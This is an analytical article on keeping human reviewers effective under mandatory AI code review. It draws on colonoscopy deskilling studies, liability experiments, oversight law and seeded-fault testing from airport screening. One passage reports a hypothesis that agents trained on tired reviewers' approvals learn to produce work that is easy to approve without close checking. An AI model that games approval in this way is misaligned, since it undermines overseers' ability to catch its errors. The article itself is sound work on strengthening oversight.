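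The centres switched the AI software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those that the same doctors did in the three months afterwards on days when it was off. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

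On days with the software on, the rate was 25.3%, about three percentage points higher than on AI-free days but lower than before the software was introduced. Someone who compared only AI days with AI-free days would have missed that decline and credited the software with a gain. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has exaggerated the benefit of AI in some randomised trials. A company could make the same mistake if it waited until everyone was used to the AI reviewer before comparing reviews with and without it.

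Something other than reliance on AI may also explain the fall. If reliance were the whole problem, turning the AI on should have made up for much of the loss, but the rate with AI was 25.3%, still below its earlier level (though not significantly so). The patients may have changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. The doctors may have been more rushed, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases.

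The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. It also seems unlikely that doctors averaging almost 28 years' experience forgot within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to having help become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention, which might pass much more quickly than a loss of skill.

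A Norwegian trial supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
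|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may last only as long as they keep using AI on other days. This is reassuring for an organisation that might one day withdraw its AI reviewer, but less so for one that keeps it, because reviewers under a mandate use AI all the time and must also notice what it misses.

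The trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had well over a year of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Other studies have more encouraging results. Pedersen and colleagues discuss one by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall over three years and the best performers improved faster. An editorial on it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a "reassuring signal", but gains from ordinary practice could again have hidden a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report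 that doctors who trained with AI went on to do better on measures of quality, although the study included only six doctors. Beginners may learn from seeing where the software puts its marks.

The Polish result is a reason for companies to watch for a decline, but it doesn't show how large a decline to expect. Code reviewers, unlike doctors performing colonoscopies, also have to work out what an author meant, and none of these studies tested anything like that.

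### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an AI agent must follow a long stream of actions, know the work well enough to judge them, and stay alert even though most need no correction. Their knowledge fades because supervising gives them little practice at doing the work, and their attention fades because problems are rare. When the agent makes a serious mistake, they are poorly prepared to notice it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983, calling it an irony of automation.

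Mitchell and colleagues add that approvals from tired reviewers could make the agents worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents whose work is easy to approve without close checking. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They agree that it would help if agents explained themselves better, as some critics propose, but point out that tired people don't read explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can mislead them. They also respond to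 the argument that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, saying that it relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

The case for protecting reviewers is strongest on attention. It fits the research on complacency and the breast screening trial, in which radiologists almost never found a cancer in a low-scoring scan. The case is weaker on lasting loss of skill. The evidence cited to show that people will not simply adapt consists of people's own accounts of mental decline and a study of brain activity during essay writing. Neither shows that overseers miss more errors.

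The slogan is also too general, because some oversight gives reviewers useful practice. Reviewers exercise their skills when they work out what a change does and how it could fail, but not when they read an AI's summary and click "approve". In the survey, 43% of developers thought code review had become less valuable for understanding their codebase, but 38% disagreed, so many still learn from it. A mandate is more likely to weaken reviewers' skills if it leaves them only summaries to approve.

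### Which remedies to try

Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to the way their teams work they had used or seen, and which two had helped most.

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to check their work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| Allow only finished changes into review | 41% | 15% |
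| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Offer training in review or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

Remedies that few people had seen could not get many votes. Among those who had seen each one, roughly two-thirds chose the author's check, slightly more chose statements of intent, and the largest share chose training. Reviewers may also have preferred measures that saved them time to measures that caught more faults. Yu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues propose further remedies, including rotation, but none of the three teams tested whether these measures help people find faults. The colonoscopy studies come closest to such a test, because they bear on whether people keep their skill by working without AI.

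**Checking by the author.** The author knows what the change is for and can correct it at once. Having to check it also makes it harder to submit code that nobody has read. One reviewer complained of trying to coach an author's AI through the author, who took "zero responsibility". An AI check before submission was the most popular use of AI in review, and 69% had used or seen it.

An author can pass the AI reviewer's comments straight to a coding agent and submit the result unread. If AI review does remove most faults before colleagues see the work, they will rarely find any, and people who rarely find faults stop looking for them. The AI review should therefore spare colleagues from checking for some faults, such as missing error handling, and leave them a specific job, such as confirming that the change does what the customer asked.

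**Statements of intent.** A statement of intent explains what a change is meant to do. AI reviewers often lack this information, and people need it to notice, for example, that code correctly calculates the wrong tax. But AI can write these statements too. Since AI-assisted coding arrived, 47% of developers have seen descriptions without the necessary context less often, and 20% have seen them more often. Over the same period, 49% have more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% have met them less often. Descriptions seem to have improved, while some authors seem to understand less of what they submit. The author should therefore write a few sentences about the purpose of a change before the agent starts, and be ready to answer questions afterwards. One engineering manager already asks his team to include a plan with each change that explains the design and the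 reasons for it.

A limit on the size of changes would address a common complaint, since 47% of the developers encountered overly large changes at least half the time. But an author could respond by splitting one large change into six small ones, which adds five items to the queue, and a reviewer who sees only one part may miss a fault in how the parts fit together. If the company also rewards people for merging more pull requests, they have another reason to split their work. A limit should allow exceptions for changes that make sense only as a whole, and one person should review all the parts of a split change.

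Suppose five reviewers each reserve eight hours a week for review, which is within the six to ten that the typical developer in the survey already spent. If a close review takes 40 minutes, about as long as developers took on small programs in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, the team can review 60 changes a week. If it receives 100, it has no time for the other 40. The team can let them wait, or merge the safest without a human reviewer under an explicit rule, as at Meta. Otherwise reviewers will probably approve them without comment, as they did at the company that doubled its output.

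Reserving hours for review therefore works only if there is also a limit on how much enters the queue. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and depth of human review alongside any output target, and decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review. Managers also have to count reviewing as work. One interviewee in the survey described having to merge three pull requests a week, a target that penalises anyone who spends the week reading a colleague's code properly.

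**Rotation and breaks.** Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much agent-written code, and Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks. Both are sensible responses to fatigue, but a reviewer who is rotated in may not know the code. Moving reviewers from one agent's code to another's may achieve little. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex (8.7 to 9.8 points). It would probably be better to move people between reviewing and writing code, or between AI-written and human-written changes, while keeping them in the part of the product they know.

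It might also have to happen often. Half of the reviewers in the habituation study had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the drift, if it is real, can begin within a few weeks at a busy company.

**Practice without AI.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their underlying task unaided, but this may not preserve their skill. Doctors in the Polish study did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived, and their detection rate without AI still fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating between AI and AI-free days was not enough to prevent it. A weekly AI-free day for code reviewers might fail in the same way, particularly if nobody tells them what they missed.

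Switching the AI off so that reviewers can practise unaided would let through faults that it could have caught. It is safer to keep the AI running but have reviewers judge the work before they see its findings, which still gives them unaided practice on real work. They then see immediately which faults the AI found and they missed, in time for someone to fix them before release.

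## Assigning responsibility for accepting and rejecting findings

A reviewer who judges the work first will sometimes disagree with the AI, and when AI review is mandatory, that disagreement usually goes on record. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently on the scans, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If the reviewer is wrong, a manager or lawyer can show that the reviewer dismissed a correct warning. A reviewer who agreed with a mistaken AI is harder to blame, so the mandate gives reviewers a reason to agree even when they have doubts.

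### Who bears the cost in each case

| | Reviewer agrees with the AI | Reviewer disagrees with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | The decision is correct, and the only cost is the time it took. | The customer or patient bears the harm, and the record points to the reviewer. |
| AI is wrong | The customer or patient bears the harm. The reviewer, the employer and the vendor can each blame another. | The decision is correct. The reviewer has spent time defending it and seldom gets any credit. |

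An organisation keeps human reviewers mainly to correct the AI's mistakes, but they get the least reward for doing so because nobody notices the accidents they prevent.

Agreeing with a false finding is especially tempting for reviewers who fear blame, because it usually causes only some needless rework and a short delay, which rarely lead to an investigation. These reviewers will therefore tend to make commission errors.

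### How jurors judge radiologists who disagree with AI

An experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025 measured this difference in blame. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that Michael Bernstein's team asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors. The jurors read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The role of a hypothetical AI varied at random.

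In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI had found the bleeding that the radiologist missed, nearly 75% did.

Some of that extra blame is reasonable, since a radiologist with a correct warning had a better chance of finding the bleeding. But jurors see only the cases that ended badly, not the false alarms that the same radiologist rightly dismissed.

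Suppose a reviewer cares only about avoiding blame, and expects 75 units of it for wrongly disagreeing with the AI and 50 for wrongly agreeing. If p is the chance that the AI is wrong, the expected blame is 75 × (1 − p) for disagreeing and 50 × p for agreeing. Agreeing carries less expected blame until p reaches 60%, so this reviewer would accept some findings that they think are probably wrong. This is a rough calculation that uses the jurors' percentages loosely, because the experiment did not include a radiologist who agreed with a false alarm.

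When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan reduced the blame on the radiologist, cutting the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein says people also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict the AI once they know it makes mistakes.

The order of reading also mattered. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, presented cases in which the AI flagged the bleeding and the radiologist missed it. About 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already showing, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Asking reviewers to judge before seeing the AI's result may therefore protect them from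 blame as well as preserve their independence. However, the radiologist missed the bleeding either way, so participants were rewarding a careful procedure rather than a better result. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading also reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

### Whether an accepted standard protects the doctor

Treatment decisions show a similar but weaker pattern. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested such decisions on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

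Each participant read one version of a story in which chemotherapy harms a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommends either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepts or rejects its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| Average rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Other dose, AI agreed | Other dose, AI disagreed |
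|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians gave it even more weight when the dose was nonstandard (0.76 points). The German public gave it weight only when the dose was standard.

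Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the risk of being sued need not discourage doctors from using AI, but their results suggest that it could discourage them from rejecting the AI's advice. Doctors who rejected unusual advice did no worse than those who accepted it, apparently because following standard care made up for losing the AI's support. A reviewer who overrides a finding is therefore probably safer if they can cite an established standard, such as a rule in the team's coding guide.

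The penalty was modest, because every average was above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment used a single story that always ended in harm, and the researchers excluded almost half of the US participants because they had not finished or had failed attention checks. None of these experiments shows how a real jury would decide after days of evidence, or how an employer would treat a software engineer.

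### Whether accountability makes people check more carefully

Some accountability is useful. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, defines accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision. This obligation might counter the tendency to check less carefully when colleagues or software are also checking.

The experimental results are mixed. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes with older cockpit automation. Telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference, but those who felt accountable regardless of what they were told made fewer errors. That second result came from a later look at the data, and those pilots may simply have been more conscientious.

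In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when the researchers held them accountable. This result is more encouraging, but the sample was small and the students' careers were not at stake.

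People who must answer to others may also follow an algorithm because they expect those others to see it as objective. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, raise this possibility for managers, but add that closer scrutiny could make the algorithm's errors stand out. An employer that makes AI review compulsory has already shown that it trusts the AI, so agreeing looks safe. Accountability probably helps when people have to show how they checked, and probably produces defensive agreement when they expect trouble only for contradicting the AI. None of these experiments compared these two conditions directly.

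### Accountability among developers

Developers also feel accountable to each other, and an AI reviewer may weaken that accountability. For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) interviewed 16 software engineers and then ran four focus groups with 23 others in February 2024. Each group first reviewed code together, then discussed ChatGPT 4's reviews of code from the participants' own work.

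The engineers said they cared about code quality because of their personal standards, integrity, pride and reputation. When a colleague reviewed their code, they came to see its quality as a shared responsibility. One said that after approving a change, they were "also on the line".

They did not feel this with the AI. One participant took its suggestions less seriously than a colleague's because nobody could hold the model accountable, and another said there was "no reputation in the game". Many praised the AI's reviews, and one suggested using it before asking colleagues, so a low opinion of the reviews does not explain the difference.

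A participant also said that with an AI reviewer, the author would be "the only person responsible". That could make some authors more careful. A follow-up paper, *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, 2025), describes engineers with an AI reviewer as answering to their own professional standards instead of to the team. That may be enough for authors with high standards, but a mandate also has to work for authors with lower ones.

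The focus groups recorded what participants said but did not measure how many faults they found. The participants were freelancers acting as a team, and in the AI session the AI replaced the colleague, whereas many mandates keep both. The study is still a good reason to name a colleague who shares responsibility for each change that a person reviews.

### What the law asks of human review

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* has been postponed. It will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the law, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. It would rarely apply to an AI reviewer for ordinary code.

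*Article 14*, on the European Commission's site, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing and border control.

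Article 14 protects overseers' ability to disagree with the AI. But knowing about automation bias does not prevent it, and the article sets no minimum for how many of the AI's errors overseers must catch. It also has no rule for what should happen to an overseer who reasonably overrides the system and turns out to be wrong.

How UK data protection law treats a decision depends on whether a person took part in it. New rules that took effect on February 5, 2026, make it easier to automate decisions with serious effects on people, provided that organisations offer safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement, and clicking "approve" without thinking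 does not count as meaningful (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean* summarises the test for meaningful human involvement as active and genuine participation, before the decision takes effect, by someone with authority to change it. Under the ICO's *Human review*, reviewers should also have suitable qualifications, training, independence and a manageable caseload. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

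The regulator recommends that organisations log each override and the reason for it. Elsewhere it asks them to log human review decisions more generally, but a company that kept only the override log would have a detailed record of everyone who disagreed with the AI and no record of those who agreed without checking its output.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green objects to relying on such rules at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, last revised 2022), he examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can say that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, front-line staff take the blame rather than the vendor or the officials who chose the system.

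Green wants institutions to be responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and give evidence that its proposed human oversight works, rather than assume that it does. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Others draw different conclusions from the same weaknesses. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, wants organisations to keep human review but state what each reviewer can see, check and stop. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that critics of human oversight focus too much on the person operating the system. On that view, the system may treat people unfairly even if the judge or doctor using it is careful.

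Green's first claim is too strong as a general rule, because people in many of the experiments described earlier caught some of the AI's mistakes. His demand for evidence is harder to answer. Public review could also become a formality, particularly if the reviewers depend on the agency for their information.

His argument applies only partly to AI review, because he wrote about algorithms that help make government decisions, whereas an AI reviewer often checks work that people would have checked anyway. But it fits well if a company uses the AI to justify having fewer reviewers and then blames the remaining ones for what they miss.

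### A responsibility rule

The payments company with the release rule could add these clauses:

1. The author is responsible for the change, and one named colleague is responsible for approving it. The head of engineering is responsible for the AI reviewer, including the faults it misses and the time its false findings waste.
2. For each serious finding, the colleague records what they checked, whether they accept or reject it. The system saves this with the AI's current error rate for that type of finding.
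3. An approval covers one version of the change. Any later edit cancels it.
4. Nobody faces discipline for a wrong decision if they checked the evidence and had a reason that a competent colleague could have accepted. This applies equally to accepting and rejecting findings, but does not protect someone who didn't look.
5. Managers may not use anyone's rate of agreement with the AI in appraisals, pay or promotion.
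6. After an incident, investigators examine the findings that people accepted, and the faults that the AI missed, as closely as the findings that people rejected.

The second clause makes agreeing take about as much effort as disagreeing. It covers only serious findings, because recording a check for every trivial comment would take time reviewers need for the code. Later investigators can use the error rate to judge how much trust the AI deserved when the colleague made the decision. This kind of information made mock jurors more lenient.

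The third clause prevents a mistake that Hopkins describes. A Florida lawyer told an appeal court that he had found and removed invented cases from an AI-written draft, but the uncorrected version was filed anyway.

Agreement with the AI is a poor measure of a reviewer's performance. Suppose the AI reports 100 faults, of which 90 are real. A reviewer who accepts them all agrees with the AI every time and makes 90 correct decisions. Another reviewer rejects eight of the ten false findings and mistakenly rejects two of the real ones. This reviewer agrees with the AI only 90% of the time but makes 96 correct decisions. Rewarding disagreement would be no better, because reviewers could reject sound findings to look independent.

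The company can still use agreement rates for each type of finding to spot problems with the AI reviewer. It also needs to back the fourth clause financially where staff could be sued personally, because its promise not to discipline them does not bind a court. It could agree in advance to pay for their legal defence and any damages, so that a reviewer with a good reason to override the AI does not have to risk their own savings to do so.

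## Testing whether human oversight still works

A promise not to punish reasonable overrides may encourage people to disagree with the AI, but it doesn't show that they catch its mistakes. Organisations tend to be too confident that their staff provide real oversight. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes the UK regulator's review of automated recruitment tools. Most employers thought the tools merely supported decisions made by their staff, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools made the decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. An organisation that mandates AI review therefore has to test its reviewers, and most of the figures it already collects are unsuitable for this.

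### Why override rates mislead

A high override rate may mean that the AI's findings are poor or that people dismiss them carelessly, while a low rate may mean that the findings are good or that people agree with whatever the AI reports. To find out which, someone has to judge whether the overrides were right.

In two American studies, Nanji and colleagues assessed whether clinicians were right to override fixed-rule medication alerts. The first covered 157,483 alerts to clinicians treating outpatients from 2009 to 2011. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of them, and when the researchers checked 600 overrides against patients' records, they judged 53% appropriate. The second covered three years of hospital inpatients and nearly 340,000 overrides, about 60% of them appropriate. These rates varied widely by type of alert.

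| Alert about | Outpatient alerts that clinicians overrode | Appropriate share of outpatient overrides | Appropriate share of inpatient overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 96.5% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 98% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85.0% | 57% | 82.5% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 62% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 26.4% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 2.2% |

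Clinicians treating outpatients overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but their overrides were usually right for allergy alerts and usually wrong for kidney alerts. The allergy alert needed better information about patients, while the kidney alert needed more attention from clinicians, a difference that the override rates alone would not have shown. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary from a US government patient safety site, cautions that the inpatient study covered one institution with an old, home-grown system.

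Judgements of appropriateness also depend on who makes them. In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed in 2020, raters within a team agreed closely, but the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 84% across studies. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers the same three years as the outpatient study and shares several of its researchers, yet it found that 68.2% of interaction overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% in the outpatient study. It sampled the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, and the software had already screened out many unimportant alerts, but neither fact obviously explains the gap. An organisation should write down its criteria before it starts and use the same ones in every audit.

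The judgements do partly predict harm. In an intensive care study in the same review, actual or potential harm from a drug followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. But about four in five overrides were appropriate, so these still preceded roughly 40% of the harm.

Even the share of overrides that experts judge appropriate can be misleading. Suppose an AI reviewer raises 100 findings, of which 80 are wrong. One engineer reads them all and overrides exactly those 80. Another overrides 80 without reading any, dismissing on average 64 wrong findings and 16 real faults. Both have an override rate of 80%. An expert would judge 80% of the second engineer's overrides appropriate, about the same share as in intensive care, even though that engineer let through 16 of the 20 real faults.

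The organisation therefore needs to measure separately the share of correct findings that people act on and the share of wrong findings that they reject. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) similarly assessed medication alerts by judging both the alert and the physician's response to it.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers have written about alert fatigue for years without agreeing on how to tell whether it is present. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave explicit criteria for identifying it. That review used the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue rather than a measure of it. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

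To detect alert fatigue, Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a statistically significant and sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other influences. By this definition, people who override most alerts from the first day are not necessarily fatigued, because the alerts may be bad. The researchers also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If the rates are similar, people may have stopped reading the alerts, whereas different rates suggest that they are still choosing which to override, though perhaps badly.

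Nobody has yet tested the proposed measure, and it has a weakness when most findings are wrong. In the example above, an engineer who dismisses all 100 findings unread still responds appropriately to 80 of them. If a team went from judging every finding correctly to dismissing them all, its score would fall only from 100% to 80%, even though the share of real faults it acted on would fall from 100% to zero. Calculating the measure separately for correct and wrong findings solves this problem. The measure still can't detect omission errors, because there is no response to judge when the AI reports nothing.

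### A test plan

The payments company should begin measuring about two months before its mandate starts, while the AI reviewer runs silently. The company needs to know how many faults people catch without the AI's help, how long they take and how often released changes cause incidents. It can't reconstruct this baseline later, and without one it could miss a decline like the one at the Polish colonoscopy centres.

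The company should then start the mandate in some teams before others. If it has 12 teams, it could draw lots for the order and add three each month. For the first three months, the teams still waiting show what would have happened without the mandate. For example, if a surge of AI-written code is making everyone's reviewing worse, the waiting teams will decline too. The comparison will be rough, because 12 teams is a small sample and engineers who review for several teams will carry habits between them, but it is still much better than comparing the whole company before and after the mandate.

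Once a team has started using AI review, the company should mainly measure the share of the AI's misses that the team catches, which is h in the earlier formula. To do this, it can plant faults that the AI reviewer fails to report. It should run the AI on each fault several times beforehand, because the findings vary between runs. It should also use the same kinds of fault for the baseline.

The company should also test whether people reject wrong findings. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information. For example, the company could add a comment that a payment function lacks an authorisation check when the function that calls it already does the check. Reviewers who trust the AI instead of looking at the calling function will ask the author for a needless change rather than reject the comment.

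Time matters as well, including the time authors spend reworking sound code. Shorter reviews are an improvement only if people still find as much.

The last outcome to track is later harm, such as outages and wrong payments. The company cares most about this, but it is slow to measure because serious incidents are rare. If 0.5% of changes cause an incident, the company would need about 15,600 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.75%. It can learn something useful much sooner by planting faults.

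### What airports have learned from planted threats

A seeded error is a fault planted in work to test whether reviewers find it. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, which adds an X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image.

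*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted threats measure a real ability. Earlier research had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

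Scoring one person reliably takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Their formula implies about 170 tests for 0.8 and 390 for 0.9. A code reviewer who met one planted fault a week would need more than three years to reach 170, so a software company should pool the results by team and not use them to rank individuals.

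Tests also need to be hard enough to distinguish good reviewers from weak ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 cabin-bag screeners, who caught almost all the fake threats. Their scores were so similar that they showed little about who was better. Harder images, shown to 74 hold-baggage screeners, gave much more reliable scores. Half of those images showed harmless bags, which made it possible to count false alarms. A software company should likewise include changes without faults in its tests, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

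Planted threats can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 test images. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats the software had added to loose items in a tray and 8% for threats it had added to a bag. People may learn to spot these flaws instead of the threats. For code, the most realistic planted faults are the company's own past ones, especially those that reached customers, rewritten to fit a current change.

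Reviewers may also realise that they are being tested. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes covert tests that local officials ran at airports. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and one small airport had struggled to find testers its screeners would not recognise. The report also found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no threat projection results in 2013, and that software problems had kept the tests switched off for long periods on some new machines. Someone outside the reviewing team should therefore plant the faults and confirm that the tests are still running.

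Finally, planting faults makes them more common, which can make people search better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which people missed targets four times as often when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide sooner that nothing is there. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied added fake threats to about 2.9% of bags, while Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the rate of real targets in baggage checks well below 1%. Reviewers may therefore catch a larger share of faults in a test than in their ordinary work. A company can still compare results from before and after its mandate if it plants faults at the same low rate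 in both periods and gives reviewers the same feedback.

Planted faults are mainly useful for measurement. In the breast screening experiment, inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image, so an organisation should not treat planted faults as a substitute for a second reviewer.

### What an audit of 50 faults can show

Suppose reviewers find 35 of 50 seeded faults before the mandate and 24 of 50 afterwards. Their detection rate has fallen from 70% to 48%, or by 22 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

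√(0.70 × 0.30/50 + 0.48 × 0.52/50) ≈ 0.096

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 19 points, so the 95% interval for the fall runs from roughly 3 to 41 points. The audit is good evidence that people are catching less, but the true fall could be very small or very large.

The interval accounts only for chance. If the second set of faults were harder, the fall would look larger than it is, so the company should write all 100 faults in advance and split them at random between the two rounds. The calculation also treats the 50 results as independent. If five reviewers handled ten faults each, one tired person could affect ten results, and the interval would need to be wider.

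A small audit can easily miss a real decline. If the detection rate has fallen from 70% to 48%, two rounds of 50 faults each have only about a 63% chance of producing a statistically significant result. For a fall from 70% to 55%, which the earlier experiments make plausible, the company would need about 160 faults in each round for an 80% chance. At 40 minutes per review, 50 faults take 33 hours of reviewers' time and 160 take 107. A small company could combine several quarterly rounds, but it would then learn of a moderate decline late.

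Human detection can also fall without the whole process getting worse. If these were contextual faults, of which the AI catches 10%, the share getting through would rise from 30% to about 47%, but the interval for that rise would just include zero. The company would have clear evidence that its people were checking less well, and slightly weaker evidence that more of these faults were reaching customers.

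### The risks of planting faults in live work

A planted fault could be released, so the system should block any change that contains one from being merged, and should tell the reviewer about the test as soon as they decide. Hospitals should not plant errors in live prescriptions at all, because a nurse might act on one before anyone intervened. They can use copies of past cases or a simulated ward instead.

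A test can do damage even when the reviewer catches the planted fault. In 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like a bomb and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, but the software did not respond. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, which affected at least 120 flights, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*. The payments company should keep a separate list of its planted faults, and someone with access to it should be on duty during every test. Otherwise, many engineers might be woken at night to deal with a fake security hole.

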